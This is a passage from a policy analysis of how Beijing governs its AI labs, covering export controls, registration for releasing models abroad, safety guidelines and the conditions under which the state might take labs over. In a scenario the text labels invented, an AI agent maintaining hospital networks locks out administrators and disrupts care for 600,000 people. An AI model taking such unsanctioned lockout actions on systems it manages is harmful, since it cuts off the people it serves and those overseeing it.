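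The rest of the catalogue also suggests that its usual purpose is economic. When officials added battery technology in July 2025, the commerce ministry said it was protecting "national economic security and development interests". CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets the additions as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in those technologies. In March 2026, the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a method for choosing which technologies to restrict. The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) links the method to fields where China has gained a global advantage. The October draft lists large AI models alongside advanced solar cells, which pose a threat only to competing manufacturers.

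Some entries fit the safety explanation. AI that writes and mutates malicious code is dangerous in anyone's hands, and the draft prohibits its export. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, the biomedical part would also prohibit exports of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens and for strengthening them by passing them repeatedly through hosts or cell cultures. An official who feared catastrophe would have listed these entries first, but the ban on exporting malicious-code AI also fits rivalry, because a government at odds with the United States would not want to export its best hacking tools.

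The entry on finding vulnerabilities could cover general-purpose frontier models or only specialised tools, depending on how officials interpret it. RANE reported that Z.AI's general-purpose model GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. Under the broader interpretation, the entry would cover such a model because of what it can do. If officials chose the narrower one, a lab could publish a model with the same ability under the automatic licence.

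Rivalry doesn't explain everything either. A government that cared only about competing with the United States might hesitate to give American companies the weights of its best models for free. Growth and influence explain most of what rivalry doesn't, because foreign developers who build on Chinese models become customers for Chinese services and perhaps, later, for Chinese chips. Publishing the weights also reveals less than it seems to, because competitors can use the model but don't learn how the lab chose its data or trained it. According to the Financial Times' sources, training data was one of the things officials most wanted to keep in China.

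The draft gives the state a say over exports, which puts it on the third step of control. Beijing kept the cost low by exempting online sales and making open release easy. Labs that license closed models to foreign firms or install them on foreign customers' machines are the most likely to lose money.

### Registration for release abroad

The two ministries introduced a registration requirement before the catalogue was final. From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company that wants to export one of the listed technologies must first register the transaction, even if the export has already begun. According to iFeng, the legal basis is Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law.

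Registration applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under a foreigner's ownership or actual control. The last condition seems to be a response to the Manus case. If it had been in force in 2025, officials could have learned of a foreign takeover before the deal closed, as long as the technology was still in China and on the list.

On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an approval, but in their announcement the ministries ask companies only to register and do not say that officials must agree. The registration is therefore closer to the first step of control than to the second or third. The account is a good guide to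 what officials want people to know, but the companies' own confirmation would be better evidence of which models they registered.

The announcement came within a week of the proposal, while foreign developers were worried that Chinese models might disappear. The same account stressed that most AI technologies would remain free to export. The announcement was most likely meant as reassurance, which serves growth.

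The form would not help much against catastrophic risk. It mainly covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the price. Those details suit a sale to a single customer, but a lab that publishes its weights cannot say who will receive them. Test results are not among the form's main items. Officials do now get advance notice of some models released only abroad, which the domestic filing procedure does not cover, and they could ask for test results later without creating a new procedure.

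### The "safe, reliable and controllable" guidelines

Guidelines on keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable" also date from October 2026. Neither their official reason nor their timing helps much in identifying the motive. The slogan is as ambiguous as *anquan* itself, and the guidelines came out in the same month as the export draft, when officials were talking about human control to almost every audience.

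Guidelines are a first step in state control because they can steer companies, but they require little sacrifice from Beijing until an agency makes part of them mandatory. A requirement to test in-house models for dangerous abilities would support the safety explanation. If the first mandatory part concerned political content or domestic chips, the guidelines would have served a different purpose.

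### Moves against motives

| Move | Step | Catastrophic risk | Political and social stability | Rivalry | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel limits (anonymous reports) | 3 | Weak | Weak | Strong | Against |
| Veto on the sale of Manus | 3 | Weak | Weak | Strong | Mostly against |
| State fund's stake in DeepSeek | 4 | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Export proposal, prohibited hacking tools | 3 | Fairly strong | Weak | Fairly strong | Neutral |
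| Export proposal, large models | 3 | Weak | Weak | Strong | Shaped the exemptions |
| Registration for release abroad | 1 | Some, as early notice | Weak | Fairly strong | Strong |
| "Safe, reliable and controllable" guidelines | 1 | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The ratings are judgements. A "weak" rating means that the motive does little to explain the move, though the officials involved may still have had that fear. Some of the "strong" ratings for rivalry could also partly reflect concern for political security, because many in the party see American pressure as a threat to its rule. On that view, keeping engineers at home protects the party as well as the industry. But that measure is still aimed at foreigners, and it would probably look the same if nobody in Beijing worried about chatbots or unrest.

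### Are the motives too mixed to separate?

A sceptic could say that the question is misconceived, because officials have several motives at once, ministries want different things, and whoever drafts an announcement picks the justification that sounds best at the time. The catalogue supports this view. In 2025 the commerce ministry defended additions to it by citing economic interests, and in 2026 it defended much the same kind of control by citing human control of AI. That language suited the moment, since Beijing and Washington had just agreed to a dialogue on AI risks.

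No single motive explains a whole document, so it is more useful to ask which provisions would disappear if officials no longer had a particular fear. Without rivalry, they would have little reason to veto the sale of Manus or restrict the design of memory chips. If they did not fear misuse, the ban on exporting malicious-code technology might remain for military reasons, but the ministry would have had less reason to make it the leading example.

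The motives are easiest to tell apart where they conflict. Safety and rivalry are both reasons to keep hacking tools away from foreigners, so that prohibition doesn't show which mattered more. They conflict over open releases, which spread a model's dangerous abilities but also win foreign users for Chinese AI. In the October draft, officials chose the automatic licence. They may have thought that no Chinese model was dangerous enough to hold back, but that is becoming harder to argue if GLM-5.2 is really close to Mythos at finding software flaws.

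The justification officials gave can also matter later, even if they chose it for convenience. The commerce ministry has now said publicly that China controls AI exports partly to keep the technology under human control. An official who wants to end automatic licences for open models can quote that statement, and the labs would find it awkward to argue that it was meant only for foreigners.

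## What could lead Beijing from supervising labs to taking them over, and what holds it back?

Beijing could take over a Chinese lab in response to a serious accident there, a war or an American breakthrough. Officials would probably suspend, inspect and instruct the lab first, because they can do this without owning it. A takeover could also drive away researchers and investment and reduce the growth they expect from AI.

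### From a danger to a takeover

No Chinese leader appears to have argued in public that the state should take over the labs to make AI safer. An official who wanted to make the case could reason in four steps:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Private companies can't contain the danger, or don't want to.
3. Inspectors who work outside a company learn of a problem too late.
4. The state could watch a few developers of its own more easily than many private ones.

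Officials have largely accepted on paper that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the evidence is growing. In August 2026 the consultancy Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that its risk indices for frontier models had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. But the danger may not come from a Chinese lab. An official who mainly fears an American model, or an altered copy of an open model on a criminal's computer, would gain little by taking over DeepSeek.

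The complaint about private companies covers two problems with different remedies. A company that can't control its model needs better science, which a change of ownership doesn't provide. Orders or penalties are needed when a company won't spend time on safety because a competitor is about to release something. State ownership might help with this second problem by removing the pressure to earn money from each release, but it would not remove the pressure to beat the United States, which officials probably feel more strongly than most founders do.

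The concern about slow inspectors is the most convincing part of the argument. China's filing procedure starts when a lab wants to offer a model to the public, and incident reports start after something has gone wrong. An undisclosed model inside a company could attack a server within minutes. The obvious remedy is to put inspectors inside the lab, with access to training records and the power to stop a training run. The state could do that without buying the company, and would still need the inspectors if it did buy it.

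### Would a state lab be safer, or only more secret?

A state lab could keep its weights off the internet, guard its buildings like a weapons laboratory and hold a model back for a year without going bankrupt, which would make theft and misuse less likely. If there were fewer developers, the few people qualified to inspect them could also spend more time on each one.

The advantage is doubtful for loss of control, because China's state labs are meant to advance AI, not to be cautious. Johnson writes that BIGAI, the state institute in Beijing, is meant to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities, and argues that the party treats artificial general intelligence as a top priority. State lab managers with a target to meet would have as much reason to skip a test as a founder with a competitor. The ministry above them would share the blame for an accident, so it would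 have a reason to overlook problems. Some of Shanxi's merged coal companies hid deaths even under state ownership.

A state takeover would almost certainly increase secrecy. China's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, translated by CBL Translations, make an exception for incidents involving state secrets, which fall under the responsible agency's own guidelines. Work at a state-run frontier lab would probably be classified more often than work at a private one. News of an accident there might reach the CAC late, and other labs would be less likely to learn from it. Independent researchers, who can now examine open Chinese models and publish their flaws, could not do so with a model the state withheld.

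The safety argument therefore supports placing inspectors inside the labs much more than state ownership. Officials could still want ownership, especially if they cared more about keeping a model from foreigners than about whether its makers could stop the model.

### Triolo's five triggers

The June 2026 essay in The Cairo Review on whether Washington and Beijing will nationalise their labs is by Paul Triolo, a long-time analyst of Chinese technology policy. He gives five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

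| Trigger | Triolo's examples | Main fear behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A lab becomes indispensable but resists guidance | Resistance over military, security or social-governance uses | Disobedience |
| A major safety or political incident | Serious cyber misuse, biological assistance, large-scale instability, political information beyond regulators' control | Catastrophe and instability |
| War or an acute crisis | Taiwan, a military confrontation with the United States, sanctions that threaten computing power | Rivalry |
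| An American or allied lab crosses a dangerous threshold | China still depends on private firms whose incentives don't match the state's | Mostly rivalry |
| The state loses control of computing power | Offshore clusters, foreign clouds, foreign capital structures | Rivalry and disobedience |

The "main fear" column is an interpretation, and only the major incident is plainly a safety or stability trigger. Triolo combines both fears in that item, which covers a model that helps someone make a pathogen as well as one that spreads political news. His concern about a breakthrough at an American lab is that China would be behind and relying on companies it could not fully direct, though there is also a safety risk, because a dangerous foreign model could attack Chinese networks. He calls an American breakthrough perhaps the most important trigger. If he is right, it is more likely than an accident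 in China to end a Chinese lab's independence.

A stand-off between Beijing and a lab it can't do without seems unlikely. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026 because it would not support mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Triolo finds no evidence that Chinese labs have been deeply involved in military work, so they have had few chances to refuse it. A Chinese founder would also be rash to refuse openly.

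Triolo expects that even after one of these triggers, Beijing would tighten its control over a lab rather than seize it straight away. He expects stricter licensing, more party and state involvement inside the company, and compulsory government access to its models. Officials might also ration computing power, restrict foreigners' access, arrange partnerships with state companies and give the lab direct orders.

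Triolo reserves formal nationalisation for a case where milder tools had failed, or where one company had become both central and unmanageable. His reason is partly that the channels for the milder tools already exist. He also thinks officials can compel a lab to cooperate but not to stay at the frontier. A nationalised lab could lose its best researchers, work more slowly and spend its time satisfying bureaucrats. Licensing lets officials decide what a lab releases, and compulsory access lets them use the model themselves. Together, these measures give officials most of what they would want from owning the company, and they could be relaxed later if they proved a mistake.

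His sequence is persuasive about formal ownership, though all those measures applied to one lab at once would amount to absorption in effect.

### An invented accident: an agent locks hospitals out of their networks

*This case is invented.* A lab in Hangzhou sells an AI agent that maintains computer networks for hospitals. At 8 a.m. one Tuesday, staff in two cities find they can't open patient records or order blood tests. Overnight, the agent misidentified the hospitals' own administrators as intruders and locked them out. The failure disrupts medical care for 600,000 people.

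The reporting deadlines come from measures that the CAC issued in September 2025 and that took effect that November. They cover companies that run networks or provide services through them, so they could apply to both the hospitals and the lab. Software defects count as well as attacks, which means that nobody has to find a hacker first. The deadlines depend on whether officials have designated a network as critical information infrastructure, as Huld, in *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1*, sets out:

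- *By 9 a.m.*, if the hospital networks are critical infrastructure, the hospitals must tell the department that oversees them and the police. For a serious incident, that department has another half an hour to tell the national authorities.
- *By noon*, if the networks are not critical infrastructure, the hospitals must tell the provincial office of the CAC. The province then has an hour to pass a serious incident on to Beijing.
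- *Within 30 days* of resolving the incident, the hospitals must send in a review of its causes, the harm, the response and who was responsible.

*China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, says hospitals also have to follow any separate rules for medical institutions. Their contracts must require outside maintenance companies to tell them promptly about incidents, so the lab would have to tell the hospitals even if they had not yet worked out what was wrong. The first report can leave out the cause, so Beijing might know by half past nine that the hospitals were down, but not that an AI agent had caused it.

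An incident that affects 600,000 people is at least "relatively serious", the lowest grade that anyone has to report. It becomes "serious" if it affects more than half of a city's population, or if a critical network is down for over an hour. If a critical network fails completely for six hours, the incident reaches the top grade, "extremely serious" (特别重大).

The **national emergency plan** of February 2025 uses the same Chinese term for emergencies that the party leadership and the State Council handle themselves. The text in Zhengzhou Daily (2025) leaves most other emergencies mainly to local governments. It classes cybersecurity incidents as "accident disasters", alongside mine accidents, fires and nuclear accidents. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the plan also lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents, and a broad consensus is forming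 in China on preparing for AI emergencies.

If patients' families gathered outside the hospitals to protest, officials could face a second kind of emergency. The plan's category of "social security incidents" covers crime, terrorism, financial trouble and what the party calls mass incidents, which Chinascope explains as large-scale protests or unrest. According to the plan, different kinds of emergency often overlap or set each other off. A safety problem caused by an AI accident could therefore become a stability problem the same day.

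On the first day, officials would mostly want the agent switched off, in these hospitals and everywhere else that uses it. Chinese law lets them suspend a company's business, close its app or revoke its licence, but only for particular violations. If the agent had also leaked patient records, the law on personal information would give them a clear basis for a suspension, but the basis would be less clear if the agent had only locked people out. In practice, a lab would hardly dispute the legal basis while hospitals were turning patients away.

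The harder choice would come in the following weeks.

Under the Cybersecurity Law as amended in 2025, a company can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for a failure with very grave consequences, and the people responsible up to 1 million yuan each. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, gives these figures. Ten million yuan is a small sum for a frontier lab. A fine would still suit a lab that had reported quickly and understood its mistake, if it were combined with a suspension and a forced redesign of the agent.

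In a takeover of operations, regulators would send their own staff to run the lab temporarily, as they did at the insurer Anbang. That would make sense if the lab couldn't stop its agent, had hidden the logs or had been bankrupted by compensation claims. It would also make sense if the hospitals couldn't work without the agent and someone had to keep it running safely. The incident rules don't provide for a takeover, so officials would need another legal basis or would have to pressure the founder into agreeing.

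Officials could merge the lab into a state company or a larger private one, as Shanxi did with its small mines. They would have to believe the problem was too many developers, and one accident is weak evidence for that. A merger would also take far too long to help the hospitals.

A fine with a suspension seems the most likely outcome, followed by stricter rules for agents in hospitals and other essential services, though concealment could change that. Under the incident rules, a company faces heavier penalties if a late or false report leads to serious harm, and lighter penalties or none if it took precautions and reported on time. This works only if reporting is safer for labs than staying quiet. If they came to expect that an honest report could lead to the founder losing the company, they would have a strong reason not to report, and officials would learn about the next dangerous agent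 even later.

### An invented rumour

In another invented case, the same lab's chatbot falsely tells users that a provincial party secretary has fled abroad with public money. Users post screenshots, which get three million views by evening.

The lab's duties here would come mainly from the content rules. TC260 also issued an emergency guide for generative AI in September 2025. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region*, the guide has three main types of incident (content, data and network attacks) and four levels of severity. A false political story fits easily into the content type. The hospital failure fits less well because the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks, as AI Safety in China noted when the guide came out. Even an AI that shares hacking techniques is classed as a content problem.

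The grading rules for cybersecurity incidents give a rough idea of how officials weigh the two kinds of harm. They have thresholds for the failure of essential services and for illegal content that spreads after someone attacks or alters a website or platform:

| Grade | People affected by a failure of essential services | Views of the illegal content |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively serious | Over 100,000, or 30% of a city | 10,000 |
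| Serious | Over 1 million, or half of a city | 100,000 |
| Extremely serious | Over 10 million, or half of a province | 1 million |

The service thresholds come from Huld and the view counts from JETRO, which also lists 100,000 social media reposts as enough for the top grade. A million views on a very large platform can therefore receive the same grade as a failure of medical care for ten million people. The invented rumour involved no hacking, so these thresholds might not apply to it, but they still suggest that officials react to political content at a much smaller scale than to a failed service.

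Officials would probably respond faster to the rumour but more harshly to the hospital failure. Censors could delete the screenshots within hours, and the CAC could take the chatbot offline until it passed a new round of questions. Officials have done this kind of work for years and would not need to own the lab to do it. The Carnegie Endowment adds that a chatbot talks to one person at a time, so a bad answer about Taiwan or Tiananmen threatens the party less than a viral post. In this case users made a private answer public, and officials might punish them more severely than the lab.

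A false rumour about a bank could be much worse. If a model's error convinced savers in several provinces that their bank was about to fail, their withdrawals could make it fail. Officials might then decide the lab was too dangerous not to take over, but it seems more likely that they would order it to block financial rumours.

### Growth and "AI Plus"

The State Council's August 2025 AI Plus plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, is probably the strongest economic restraint on a takeover. It stresses the value of open-source models and the wider use of AI. The Chinese text sets targets of more than 70% uptake of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

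The Five-Year Plan that followed in March 2026 made AI Plus a top national priority but also called for safe and orderly development, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). The plan mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the previous one, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. A separate manufacturing plan calls for 1,000 industrial agents and 500 demonstration projects by 2027.

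Such numbers can mean less than they seem to. The Carnegie Endowment calls AI Plus a "policy meme", a rallying cry that helps officials get money and permission for their projects. But a great many officials have joined in. The north-eastern province of Liaoning, for example, promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. These projects depend on cheap, capable models that keep improving, and most local governments cannot afford to train their own. If a takeover stopped DeepSeek or Alibaba from publishing good models, officials across China would miss their targets.

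Beijing's desire for growth is a stronger reason to avoid a disruptive takeover than to avoid state ownership itself. A state-owned lab that kept its staff and kept releasing models would serve AI Plus just as well. AI Plus also makes a large accident more likely, because an agent that fails can do more damage when thousands of hospitals, factories and power stations use it.

### People, cities and the law

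Researchers are the asset Beijing would most easily lose in a takeover. Triolo lists what the best Chinese labs need, including elite engineers, open research networks, paying customers and the freedom to experiment, and notes that Chinese policy papers raise concerns about pay and the movement of staff between companies and institutes. Officials can keep engineers in the country by holding their passports, but they can't force them to come up with good ideas. Provincial officials have also reportedly told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek, which suggests that they know the company's value lies in its people. This restraint would weaken if the state took over every lab at once, since unhappy researchers would then have nowhere else in China to go, though they could still do as little work as possible.

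**Local governments** have invested heavily in private AI companies and compete to attract them. Many issue computing vouchers, which typically cover 30 to 60% of a company's spending on rented machines for training models. American Affairs puts a standard voucher at $140,000 to $200,000, while Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. Hangzhou's voucher programme is worth 10 billion yuan over four years, and the city also pays companies a bonus of 1 million yuan for making a model open source. Its officials advance by showing visible results in favoured industries, and having DeepSeek and Alibaba in the city is a highly visible result.

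They would therefore have good reason to resist if Beijing merged DeepSeek into a national champion based elsewhere, though they might be happy to own part of DeepSeek themselves. Their interest in keeping the lab in Hangzhou could also tempt them to play down an accident there.

**The Private Economy Promotion Law** of 2025, one of the legislative tasks set by the Third Plenum, confirms that private companies are an important part of China's "socialist market economy". Triolo connects it with the "two unwavering principles", the party's formula for supporting both public and private business. The law would make seizing a lab embarrassing, particularly while the party is trying to persuade entrepreneurs to invest, but it probably would not prevent it. Party leaders who believed that a lab endangered the country could easily say that national security came first, and the founder would have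 no realistic way to challenge them.

### Tools that may already be enough

Officials may never need to take over a lab, because they can already get so much from it. Triolo describes the state as building an "exoskeleton" around private AI companies. SASAC, the agency that supervises central state-owned companies, is pushing them to invest in computing power and work with open-source developers. The Five-Year Plan adds government purchases of computing services, model evaluation, and national monitoring and dispatch of computing power. A lab that wanted state customers and cheap computing power would have to accept the conditions attached.

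Johnson thinks state control has already gone a long way. He says the party is running a centralised national project to reach artificial general intelligence, in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. American Affairs considers the plan less settled and argues that Beijing is letting several routes to advanced AI develop because it has not chosen one. Some researchers want to build ever larger language models, and others favour robots that learn from the physical world.

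Neither account suggests an early takeover. On Johnson's account, the state can already direct the labs without owning them, and on American Affairs' account, a takeover would force officials to back one approach before they know which will work. Triolo sees the danger for China as gradual "over-steering", in which state supervision becomes so heavy that the labs stop being inventive, even without a decision to nationalise them.

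### Carnegie's four eras

The Carnegie Endowment claims that the party tightens control when it believes China is strong and loosens control when it believes China is behind. To support this claim, Carnegie divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras.

| Era | How China saw its AI | Economy | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Invested heavily and made few rules |
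| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in some fields | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Fined platforms, took board seats and regulated algorithms |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023 | Softened its AI rules and delayed a general AI law |
| Crossroads, since early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak, with venture funding for AI start-ups down by nearly half in early 2025 | Required labels and restricted DeepSeek's staff and investors |

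China had problems beyond AI when the Catch-Up Era began. The United States had just imposed chip controls, property companies were failing, and crowds had protested against Covid lockdowns. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure.

The Carnegie Endowment says that technological confidence and the economy pushed Beijing's policy in the same direction until 2025, and that nobody can be sure what Beijing will do now that they don't. Its own figures don't quite fit that account. In the Go-Go Era, the economy was growing well, but China thought it was behind in AI and the state left companies alone. The crackdown began in 2020, a bad year for growth, when many in the party believed that China had caught up. In both cases, confidence in the technology seems to have mattered more than the growth rate. If so, we would expect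 tighter control in the Crossroads Era despite the weak economy, and the travel limits, the Manus veto and the export proposal all fit. But rivalry with the United States explains those measures at least as well.

The pattern does not predict a takeover, however. Even at its most confident, in 2021, the party left the big platforms in private hands.

If an American lab suddenly moved far ahead, the pattern the Carnegie Endowment describes suggests that Beijing would loosen control, as it did the last time China felt behind. Triolo thinks instead that an American breakthrough could be Beijing's strongest reason to take control. Beijing's response would probably depend on the kind of breakthrough. ChatGPT was a commercial product, and officials could reasonably hope that private companies would copy it if left alone. But an American model that could break into China's power grid would be a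 military threat, and officials would be much less willing to wait for DeepSeek and Moonshot to respond.

### Could one large accident sweep the restraints away?

Someone who expects a takeover can reply that these restraints all depend on leaders weighing the harm a takeover would do, and that leaders stop weighing it after a disaster. Shanxi announced its mine mergers within weeks of a deadly disaster. The Carnegie Endowment itself warns that the balance between development and security could shift if worries about domestic stability or foreign tensions grow. If an AI agent caused hundreds of deaths, growth targets and the promotion law would matter little, and no mayor would risk defending the lab that built it.

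This objection is serious and probably holds for the lab responsible. Its founder would probably go to prison, and the state might well take over what was left of the lab. The objection is weaker for the rest of the industry. Talent would be as scarce after an accident as before it, and officials would need the country's best researchers, many of them at other labs, to find out what had gone wrong. Officials could also still try drastic measures short of ownership, such as compulsory testing and inspectors inside the labs.

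But if a second disaster happened under those stricter rules, officials could say that they had tried supervision and it had failed, and the founders would find that very hard to answer.
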